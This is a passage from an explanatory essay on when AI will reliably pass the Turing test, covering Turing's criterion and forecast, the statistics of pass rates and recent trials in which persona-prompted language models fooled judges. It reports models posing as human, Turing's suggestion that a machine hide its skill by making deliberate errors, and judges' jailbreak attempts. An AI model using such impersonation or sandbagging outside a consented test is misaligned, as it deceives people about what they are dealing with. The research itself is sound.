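# When AI will reliably pass the Turing test, and what that would say about general intelligence and inventiveness

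## What the Turing test is and what Turing predicted

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether that partner is human. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, when only a few electronic computers existed, and for most of the time since then no program came close to passing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass short versions of it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports five-minute games in which judges had to say which of two partners was the human and which was the machine. They picked one model as the human 73 percent of the time. The significance of such a result depends on what Turing asked for, and popular accounts of his paper often confuse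 two things that he treated separately.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing began with the question of whether machines can think but declined to answer it in that form. He thought that defining "machine" and "think" by common usage would reduce it to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

Three people play the game: a man, a woman, and an interrogator who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, receives typed answers so that their voices can't identify them, and must finally decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might say that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy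 was probably to answer truthfully. Insisting that she is the woman wouldn't help, because the man can say the same thing.

Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's part. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, finds this unlikely, because later in the same paper a man plays opposite the machine, and in 1952 Turing described the machine as pretending to be a man. In most modern versions, the players' sex doesn't matter, and the interrogator only has to decide who is human. These versions keep Turing's word "witnesses" for the hidden players, and some writers follow Copeland in calling the human witness a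 "foil".

The typed format disguises voices, and it also separates intellectual ability from physical ability, so a machine loses nothing by having no face. Within those limits, the interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, which the witness solves in fifteen seconds, and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits half a minute and answers 105,621, though the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, because perfect answers would expose it.

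### A criterion and a prediction

Under Turing's criterion, the machine does well if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify the players when a man imitates a woman. Suppose interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100. A machine would then have to mislead them in at least 40 games out of 100 to meet the standard. As Copeland points out, this makes the man-and-woman game part of the scoring, although many readers have taken it for a mere introduction. The criterion sets no fixed percentage. Proudfoot (2024) notes in *The Turing Test* that Turing also did not specify how long a game should last or how many games to play before judging the machine.

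Turing also did not offer the criterion as a definition of thinking. He raised the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He called the objection a strong one, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. On this view, playing the game well is enough to establish that a machine thinks, though a machine that fails might think too.

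Later in the paper, before answering his critics, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes). The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the prediction allows for a machine that average interrogators can still identify more often than not.

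*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a study of machines that imitate particular individuals, states that the five-minute, 70 percent figure is part of Turing's forecast for the year 2000, not his criterion for passing the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same distinction and treats the percentage and the time limit as settings that an experimenter can change. The test could therefore be a good one even if the forecast was badly wrong.

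Accounts of the test still differ on what counts as passing. Proudfoot finds that some use Turing's forecast as the pass mark, some require the machine to convince the interrogator more often than chance, and others compare its results with those of the game played by a man and a woman. A machine that fools its judges in 35 percent of games would pass by the first standard and fail by the second. The third standard can't be applied until people have played the original game for comparison. The five-minute limit has also caused confusion. Jones and Bergen write that Turing suggested it for the test, but the figure appears only in his forecast, and they also describe it as a convention of the later literature.

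Turing had rough reasons for thinking the work could be done in fifty years. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish in that time, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He wanted a faster method and suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

Two years later, Turing gave a longer estimate for a harder version of the game, in which no questions were barred. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. That means 2052 at the earliest. The article presents this as proof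 that he never expected a machine to pass around 2000, which is fair only if fooling an average judge 30 percent of the time does not count as passing. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier one assumes five minutes with an average interrogator and a modest success rate, while the later one lets the questioner ask anything. Turing evidently thought the harder conditions could add half a century or more to the wait.

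### Two-party and three-party tests

The 1950 game is a three-party test with one interrogator, one human witness and one machine. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing described a version in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness, which is sometimes a person and sometimes a machine. The machine succeeds if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. This version is the origin of the two-party test, in which a judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human.

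Turing saw a weakness in the jury version of the test. Jurors afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. A judge could also call every witness human, which would pass every machine. In both cases the verdict doesn't depend on the conversation. A two-party test therefore has no fixed guessing rate, and a machine's score means little unless it is compared with how often the same judges call real people human. A machine score of 55 percent is impressive if real people score 60 percent, but much less so if they score 90.

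The three-party test removes this difficulty. The judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and has to choose which. If the conversations contain no useful clue, the judge will pick the machine half the time, however the judge guesses, as long as the experimenter assigns the witnesses' positions at random. The guessing rate is therefore 50 percent. Jones and Bergen call the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human its win rate. A win rate far below 50 percent means that judges can tell the two apart, and one close to 50 percent means that they cannot. A rate well above 50 percent means that judges detect a difference but take it as a sign that the machine is the human.

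Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for a machine than the two-party test, because the judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's instead of relying only on a general idea of how people talk. Results from earlier language models support this, since judges in three-party tests identified those models as the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

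The earliest program that people commonly connect with the test is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA followed fixed rules, looking for keywords in what the user typed and replying with a stock phrase or the user's own words rearranged. With its best-known script, DOCTOR, it sounded something like a psychotherapist. Users credited it with human qualities anyway, a tendency that researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Wellyanto and colleagues note that Weizenbaum himself objected to treating the program as a candidate for Turing's test. He had good grounds, because a user with no reason to suspect anything is far easier to fool than an interrogator who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to find out which.

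The Loebner Prize, an annual competition, put programs in front of judges who knew what they were looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that fairly obvious lines of questioning exposed every entry in the decade before 2000, and that leading researchers regarded the contest as an embarrassment to the field. Entrants built their programs to win the minor prize for the year's best competitor, and did not expect the same tricks to lead to a program that could pass the test.

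In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a program had passed the Turing test. The program, which played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy named Eugene Goostman, had fooled 33 percent of the judges. The organisers made the mistake described above and treated the 30 percent in Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The result was weak evidence even for the forecast, because the trial was very small. If ten judges out of thirty are wrong, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 51 percent. In earlier trials of the same kind, PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991 and Cleverbot fooled a still larger share in 2011, though nobody now considers either program a landmark.

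Critics also complained about the character, since a boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for any mistake or gap in his knowledge. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" in the 1952 broadcast, and a false identity is one of them. A longer conversation or a more skilful judge would be a better response to such a trick.

### Language models, general intelligence and inventiveness

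Programs such as ELIZA depended on rules that people had written. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical connections, which learns the statistical patterns of language from an enormous amount of text and from further training with feedback on its answers. This training is closer to Turing's idea of educating a machine than to his sixty programmers. The model composes a reply piece by piece, basing each piece on its instructions and the conversation so far. Language models improved quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as not close to passing.

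General intelligence is the ability to learn and do well across the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, because its ability is too narrow. Turing's test is relevant to general intelligence because the interrogator may move from chess to poetry to arithmetic at will. But any one conversation covers only a few subjects, and it tests only what a witness can put into writing.

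Inventiveness, or creativity, is the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable. Neither a random string of words nor a perfect recital of a famous proof meets both conditions. Turing discussed originality in his paper when he answered Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing engine cannot originate anything, but his game does not require originality. In his sample dialogue, the witness loses nothing by declining to write a sonnet, since plenty of people would do the same.

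News that a machine has passed the Turing test therefore leaves three questions open. When will a machine pass reliably, meaning at some stated rate, such as 99 percent, against all kinds of judges, on any topic and in long conversations? Would such a machine have general intelligence? Would it be as inventive as a human?

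## What passing 99 percent of the time could mean

A forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test 99 percent of the time is incomplete unless it specifies what the percentage measures. It could be the percentage of games won, verdicts of "human", conversations without a telltale mistake, judges who can't find the machine, or whole tests passed. The choice matters because a machine that won 99 percent of its games would be a poor imitation of a person, and even a perfect imitation might not pass 99 percent of its tests unless each test were very large.

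### Winning 99 percent of three-party games

In a three-party test, a judge who can't tell the machine from the human will pick the machine as the human about 50 percent of the time. A machine picked 99 percent of the time would therefore differ from people in some way that judges noticed almost every time. Anyone who reversed the judges' verdicts would identify the human 99 percent of the time, so the machine would be as easy to distinguish from a person as one picked only 1 percent of the time.

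Psychologists measure how well an observer separates two kinds of thing with a quantity that they call d′ ("d prime"). Suppose that each witness gives the judge an impression of humanness, and that the strength of this impression varies between conversations. For human witnesses it follows a bell curve, and for the machine it follows another bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. The judge picks whichever witness makes the stronger impression. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, so the formula for this forced choice is:

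win rate = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A d′ of zero gives a win rate of 50 percent. A positive d′ means the machine seems more human than people do, and a negative one means it seems less human.

Jones and Bergen found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its five-minute games and the later GPT-5 won 59 percent of its fifteen-minute games. Both used a persona prompt, a set of instructions giving the model a human character and style to play. The table converts these win rates, and 99 percent, into d′. The last column gives the number of games needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from 50 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

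| Win rate | d′ | Human conversations that seem less human than the machine's average one | Games needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | no difference to detect |
| 59% | 0.32 | 63% | about 240 |
| 73% | 0.87 | 81% | about 35 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 99.95% | 6 |

The exact distances depend on assuming equal bell curves. But a true win rate other than 50 percent shows a difference whatever the shape of the curves.

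Reversed verdicts do occur. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges pairs of short written answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a language model. They scored the judge rather than the machine, so a positive d′ means that the judge did better than chance. When GPT-4 acted as the judge and had to pick the human's answer, its d′ was −1.11, because it tended to choose the longer answer, which usually came from the machine. When it had to pick the machine's answer, it again favoured the longer one, which was now usually the correct choice, and its d′ rose to 0.79.

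Researchers disagree about whether a machine passes if judges take it for the human more than 50 percent of the time. Kabbach argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) that it does not, because the machine must be indistinguishable from a human, and one that judges systematically take for the human is distinguishable. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. They argue that judges might well prefer one of two real people, so a machine should be allowed to seem more human than most people do.

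Their reply is reasonable for a win rate of 59 percent and perhaps for 73, because some people could do much better than average against other people, even though the average win rate in those games has to be 50 percent. It is much less convincing at 99 percent. Even if judges ranked everyone with perfect consistency, only about one person in a hundred would rank high enough to win 99 percent of games, and real judges are inconsistent, which makes such people rarer still. A win rate of 99 percent would matter to someone worried about fraud, since a swindler gains from a machine that seems more human than people do, but it would not show that the machine was like a person.

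### Judges who call the machine human 99 percent of the time

In a two-party test, the figure could mean that judges call the machine human in 99 conversations out of 100. That score means little unless we also know how often they call real people human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a five-minute test in which judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent and ELIZA 22 percent. The paper counted GPT-4's result as a pass because it did not differ significantly from 50 percent. But GPT-4's rate was significantly lower than the rate for people, so the verdicts still gave some evidence of who was human.

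Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, uses the 50 percent standard for the three-party test and compares the machine with people in the two-party test. An earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), also considers this comparison but suggests it may be unfair, because the machine has to deceive the judge while a person only has to be honest. That is a good reason to admire a machine that comes close, but one that falls short is still distinguishable from people.

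Real people don't come near 99 percent in these tests. In a test with speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly classified dialogues between two people about 70 percent of the time. A machine that scored 99 percent with similar judges would greatly overshoot. For a two-party test, d′ is the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the machine's rate and Φ⁻¹ of the people's rate, where Φ⁻¹ is Φ worked backwards. The result for a machine at 99 percent varies widely:

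- If judges call real people human 67 percent of the time, d′ is 1.89, and the machine would win about 91 percent of three-party games.
- If they call real people human 95 percent of the time, d′ is 0.68, and the machine would win about 69 percent.
- If they call real people human 99 percent of the time, d′ is zero.

On the same scale, GPT-4's 54 percent against 67 percent comes to −0.34, and ELIZA's 22 percent to −1.21. A machine can also overshoot in practice. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read transcripts of other people's tests judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the real people.

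Even if judges called both people and a new machine human 99 percent of the time, the machine might not be convincing, because judges who call nearly everyone human would give ELIZA the same score. The experimenter therefore needs to include a weak program like ELIZA in the same trial. If judges still recognize it as a machine, the equal scores are evidence that they can't tell the new machine from a person.

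### Conversations without a slip

A forecaster might instead mean that in 99 percent of conversations, the machine makes no mistake that exposes it. A mistake exposes the machine only if a person would almost never make it, so typing errors and wrong sums don't count. The wrong total in Turing's sample dialogue would probably help a machine pass.

Suppose each of the machine's messages has the same small probability p of containing such a slip, and that slips occur independently. A conversation with n messages from the machine is free of slips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which has to be at least 0.99. Conversations in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages, about 11 of them from the machine. With n set to 11, the machine can slip in at most about one message in 1,095. A two-hour conversation at the same pace would contain 88 messages from the machine, which lowers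 the limit to about one in 8,756. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the machine sent about four messages per conversation, so the limit is one in 399.

The same calculation shows that a good record in short conversations can mislead, so a slip-free rate means little without the length of the conversation. A machine that exposed itself in 1 percent of its messages would get through about 90 percent of fifteen-minute conversations without a slip, but only 41 percent of two-hour ones. Even a machine that just reached 99 percent in fifteen-minute conversations would fall to about 92 percent in two-hour ones.

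Independence is a convenient assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. Long conversations may go worse than it predicts because any two messages might contradict each other. Eleven messages contain 55 pairs, while 88 contain 3,828, about seventy times as many. Results may be better than predicted if slips cluster in a few conversations that go badly from the start, leaving the rest clean. The little evidence available doesn't show slips accumulating. Jones and Bergen found no relation between the number of messages in a fifteen-minute game and the judge's accuracy, but we can infer little from that about two hours of questioning by a judge who tries to provoke mistakes.

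If a slip always loses the game for the machine and judges otherwise guess, a machine with no slips in 99 percent of its conversations would win half of those, or 49.5 percent of all its games. An experimenter would need about 78,000 games to have a good chance of telling this win rate from 50 percent. Having skilled readers search transcripts would be a more practical way to find such rare slips than counting verdicts.

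### Judges who do no better than chance

A win rate is an average over judges, so it can hide a few who catch the machine every time. Suppose one judge in ten always identifies the human and the other nine are right 44.4 percent of the time. Their combined accuracy is 50 percent, so the machine seems to have passed perfectly. It would have passed on Kabbach's reading of Turing, which takes the "average interrogator" in Turing's forecast to be mainly a mathematical abstraction, the pooled judgment of a whole jury. But anyone who wants to know whether people can expose the machine would conclude that it failed, because one judge in ten always does.

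Passing 99 percent of the time could therefore mean that 99 percent of judges, including experts, do no better than chance. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) also counts judges. It proposes that a machine passes a two-party test when no judge identifies it as a machine, but concedes that this may be too strict and suggests that fooling 90 percent of judges might be enough. Even 90 percent is a strange requirement, because real people convinced only about two-thirds of judges in the two-party test described above. Chance is a better standard because it doesn't require the machine to convince judges more often than real people do.

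If a machine is said to pass with "experts included," the experts have to form a separate group large enough to give its own result. If only one judge in 200 were an expert, every expert could expose the machine in every game while the other 99.5 percent of judges did no better than chance.

It is unclear whether such skilled judges exist. Jones and Bergen found that people who reported knowing more about language models were no more accurate, but their study did not specifically recruit experts. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at the task when asked to pick out GPT-5's written answers, but found no such advantage when the task was to pick out the human's.

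Measuring one person's skill also takes many games. In the five-minute three-party study, each participant judged four games. A guesser gets all four right one time in 16, so if all 284 participants had guessed, about 18 would have had perfect scores. A judge whose true accuracy is 75 percent needs about 23 games to have an 80 percent chance of scoring significantly better than guessing at the 5 percent level. Even that level is too loose here, because it would label five in every hundred guessers as skilled, when the standard allows only one skilled judge in a hundred. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand raises the requirement to roughly 60 games per judge.

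### Proving that judges are at chance

An ordinary significance test can't establish that judges do no better than chance, or that the difference is negligible. The test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. Unsurprising data may mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether slimmed-down models still match the originals, points out that nothing is detectable with a small enough evaluation.

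Judges picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human in 23 percent of the five-minute three-party games. If a test had only ten games and counted as a pass any score not significantly below 50 percent, ELIZA would fail only by winning no games or one. It would pass about 71 percent of the time because the test is so short.

Real trials can have a milder version of the problem. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with 36 judges. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so the machine passed by the researchers' preset criterion. With the undecided judges left out, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent. If judges could identify the human 60 percent of the time, a trial of this size would still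 find no significant difference from chance about four times in five.

Jones and Bergen recognised the difficulty and used ELIZA as a check. Their judges identified it far more often than chance, so they weren't all guessing blindly. This shows that the experiment could detect a large difference, but it might have missed a small one.

An equivalence test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin within which differences don't matter, say five percentage points, so that any win rate between 45 and 55 percent counts as equal to 50. The test then assumes that the true win rate lies outside this range. The machine counts as equivalent only if one test rejects a true win rate of 45 percent or lower and another rejects one of 55 percent or higher. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a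 simple procedure in which both tests succeed at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the margin.

The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 show the difference between the two methods. With a persona prompt, it won 84 of 151 fifteen-minute games, or 56 percent, which was not significantly different from 50. The 90 percent interval runs from about 49 to 62 percent, so the result fails an equivalence test with a margin of five points, or even ten. The lower end of the interval does suggest that judges probably identified the human no more than 51 percent of the time. That is good evidence that they had little or no success in exposing the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's conversation was equivalent to a person's.

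Establishing equivalence takes many games. If the true win rate is exactly 50 percent, an experimenter needs about 860 games for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rate is within five points of 50. A margin of ten points requires only about 210 games, but a margin of one point requires more than 21,000.

The choice of margin is a judgment, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a system that imitates students' work. When 71 people made 852 judgments about whether samples were real, they were right 52.8 percent of the time, with a d′ of 0.15. The paper used a margin of 0.3 and concluded that the imitations were equivalent to real work. In a three-party game, a d′ of 0.3 corresponds to a win rate of 58 percent, so under a similar margin GPT-5's 59 percent would be almost equivalent to 50. The BEAGLE result would also have failed the equivalence test if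 the standard error had been a tenth larger. The reported standard error matches what 852 independent judgments would give, but each person made about twelve, and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own workings, reports the tightest margin its data support rather than choosing one. By the same method, Llama 3.1's fifteen-minute result supports equality only to within about 12 points, and the Finnish result to within about 16. The paper also warns that with more than 11,000 trials, an ordinary significance test will detect a difference even when it is far too small to matter. A near-perfect imitation could therefore fail a very large Turing test, even though ELIZA could pass a very small one.

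### Passing 99 percent of whole tests

The percentage could also refer to complete tests, each with many games and a rule for deciding whether the machine has passed. This is perhaps the most natural meaning of "passes 99 percent of the time", but what it implies about the machine depends heavily on the rule. If a three-party test has 100 games and the machine needs only 30 wins, as in the common misreading of Turing's forecast, a machine with a true win rate of about 41 percent will pass 99 percent of such tests, even though judges correctly identify it in most games.

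If the machine's score must not be significantly below 50 percent, it needs 42 wins. A perfect imitation then passes only about 96 percent of tests, because it sometimes gets 41 wins or fewer by chance. To pass 99 percent, a machine would need a true win rate of about 53 percent, so it would have to seem slightly more human than people do. Under the equivalence rule with a margin of five points, a perfect imitation needs about 860 games per test to pass 80 percent of tests, and about 1,780 to pass 99 percent.

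Showing with 95 percent confidence that a machine passes at least 99 percent of the time takes at least 299 trials, all of them successes. If the true rate were only 99 percent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. One failure raises the number of trials needed to 473, and two raise it to 628. The machine's true rate also has to be above 99 percent for it to have a fair chance of meeting this standard. At 99.5 percent it would complete a run of 299 only about 22 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 74 percent of the time.

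The same 299 trials are needed whether a trial is a game won, a conversation without a slip or a judge who stays at chance, but the number of games varies enormously. A run of 299 conversations is easy to organise. At roughly 60 games each, 299 judges would play about 18,000 games, and 299 equivalence tests of 1,780 games each would take more than half a million. The trials must also be independent and varied. Ten judges who play thirty games each don't provide 300 independent trials, and a perfect record with American students on everyday topics doesn't show that the AI would pass with Finnish engineers.

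### The meaning that best fits "reliably"

The share of whole tests passed fits the word "reliably" best. A pass is the outcome of a test, and it is reliable if it happens again with different judges, human witnesses and topics. A slip-free rate helps explain why long tests are harder, but it doesn't include the judges' verdicts. A count of judges who do no better than chance shows whether anyone can expose the machine, but it could come from one occasion with one set of topics.

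A 99 percent pass rate could come from easy tests, so each test needs a demanding rule for passing. The most suitable rule is that informed judges, with experts as a separate group, beat chance by no more than a small margin that the organisers state in advance. Under this rule, a machine that fooled less experienced judges 99 percent of the time could still fail. If it consistently seemed more human than real people, judges who learned the results of earlier games could reverse their verdicts and identify it.

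Researchers can estimate the pass rate from one large trial instead of running hundreds of such tests. If many judges each play many games, researchers can measure the average win rate and how much it varies between judges and topics. From those figures they can calculate how often the machine would pass a test of a given size. The estimate would depend on how they model that variation, and it would hold only for judges and conversations like those in the trial.

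## How often language models pass now

Most published trials measure how often judges take a language model for a person in a short conversation, not how often the model would pass a whole test. With the right instructions, some models are now judged human at least as often as real people in chats of five or fifteen minutes with ordinary judges. The same models do much worse without those instructions, and a different group of judges can change how often a model is taken for a person by almost twenty percentage points.

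### Two-party tests of earlier models

More than 1.5 million people played a two-party game that Jannai and colleagues described in 2023. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another person or a language model playing a character, then guessed whether their partner was human. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players guessed right in 68 percent of all games but in only 60 percent of games with a model, so the models passed for human about 40 percent of the time.

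GPT-4 did somewhat better in Jones and Bergen's early two-party tests. In the first, judges called it human in 49.7 percent of games with its best prompt, compared with 66 percent for real people. In the second, the rates were 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people. A later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, reached 77 percent, but Jones and Bergen quote that figure without the matching rate for people, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o matched or exceeded them.

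In three-party tests, though, judges still caught older models more than 90 percent of the time.

### A three-party test with 1,023 games

That changed with the three-party study that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. The average age was 21 for the students and 39 for the online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as a human witness.

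Each judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The software briefly delayed each of the machine's replies, depending on its length, because an instant answer would have revealed the machine. Judges had five minutes but could stop sooner. They then said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice, without learning whether they were right. A typical conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

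GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts included recent news and facts that participants would know, such as the pay for the online study or the psychology courses offered that term. GPT-4o played with the plain prompt only, and ELIZA served as a check that judges could recognize a weak program.

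The table gives the win rates, along with those from a later fifteen-minute version of the test.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
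| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50 percent in both groups. Llama 3.1's combined score of 56 percent is harder to interpret, because it averages a score well above 50 percent in one group with a score slightly below 50 percent in the other. If the two groups had been equally good at the task, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 trials.

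Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch. But the students were more accurate than the online participants with all but one of the questioning strategies the researchers identified, so local knowledge may not fully explain their advantage.

These win rates imply very different pass rates for whole tests. In the earlier example, a machine needs 42 wins in 100 games to pass. GPT-4.5 with the persona would almost never fail that test with either group of judges. Llama 3.1 with the persona would almost always pass with the online participants, but only about 78 percent of the time with the students. Even that estimate is very rough, because the students judged it in only 108 games. Its true win rate with them could plausibly be between 36 and 55 percent, which would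 put its pass rate anywhere from about 14 percent to more than 99 percent.

The 42-win rule is also lenient, and an equivalence test would fail GPT-4.5 nearly every time.

### How much the prompt matters

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won half as often, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either students or online participants. Students did much better than chance at telling both GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 from a human when the models had the plain prompt. Online participants did not do significantly better than chance against either model, but this is weak evidence of a pass because each model played only 70 to 76 games with them. GPT-4.5 won 42 percent of its games with online participants, and its true rate could have been as low as 32 percent.

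One might therefore credit the pass to the person who wrote the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that a model without any would lose at once by admitting that it is an AI. They add that a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

Both points are sound, and Turing himself allowed the machine to use tricks. But the plain prompt did explain the task, and the models still did badly until someone gave them a suitable character to play. The researchers chose this persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 because they did best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. The figure of 73 percent comes from new games, so the selection doesn't inflate it, but it measures one model with one well-chosen persona and is weak evidence of how that model would do with a different one, such as a retired engineer.

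For their Finnish test in May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the participants received and asked it to write instructions for playing the imitator. They used those instructions as the prompt in every game, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human witness's answer to the same question.

Each participant was a judge in one game and a witness in another at the same time. A judge's question went to both witnesses, and their answers appeared together. The judge then said which witness they thought was human, how certain they were, and why. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict.

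The researchers registered a prediction in advance that the model would fail. Models learn from far less Finnish text than English, and everyday Finnish is very different from the formal Finnish used in most printed text. Most of the people who signed up also used language models at least once a month, so they had some idea of how such systems write.

The final verdicts nevertheless split almost evenly, and judges did no better on single questions. They judged 66 of 178 correctly and 70 incorrectly, and were undecided on the other 42.

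The result suggests that a recent model can write its own prompt well enough to pass as human with ordinary judges, though the trial was too small to rule out some success by the judges. It also doesn't show how much the self-written prompt helped, because the trial didn't test the model with a plain one. The rule about length certainly helped the model, since judges could easily spot an answer three times as long as a person's.

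### What judges asked and what misled them

Jones and Bergen classified what judges asked in the five-minute games. Judges made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61 percent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. In 19 percent, they asked the witness directly whether it was human, and in 13 percent they tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning like those in Turing's sample dialogue.

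Judges were most accurate in games where they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, but few judges tried either. Those who did may simply have been better judges, so it isn't clear that the tactics themselves helped. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Models have learned from a vast amount of writing about experiences such as being in love, and can produce similar writing.

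When judges explained their verdicts, 27 percent of their reasons concerned the witness's writing style, such as a typing error, and 23 percent concerned the flow of the conversation. Many judges said only that they had a feeling. Judges were most often correct when they cited how the witness handled questions, such as by answering with another question, or what the witness did not know. A witness who did not know something that any AI should know was usually a person.

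Some judges chose ELIZA for a similar reason. They thought that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

In the Finnish test, judges who relied on writing style were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen classified each of the 178 verdicts by its main reason. Of the 58 based on language, 39 were wrong. Judges usually took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, citing details such as a missing comma or a word form comparable to "gonna", but the model could write that way too.

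Judges did better when they relied on other clues. Among the 73 verdicts based on signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings, right ones outnumbered wrong ones by ten. Among the 24 based on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models, the margin was seven, just short of statistical significance. The overall score was therefore near chance partly because good and bad clues cancelled out. A judge who learned to ignore slang might do better. The exact margins are uncertain, because the two researchers agreed only moderately when they first sorted the verdicts.

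The two studies seem to disagree about personal experience because they measured different things. Jones and Bergen classified what judges asked about, and found that personal experience was a poor subject for questions in San Diego. The Finnish researchers classified what judges relied on when they decided, and found that it was a fairly good basis for verdicts. Many judges may ask about someone's childhood but then decide based on something else, such as punctuation.

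The judge's own experience of the topic may also matter. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven ran with Ilkka Arminen. The model could produce the facts and slang of climbing, but not a convincing account of fear or the discipline of training.

### Longer conversations

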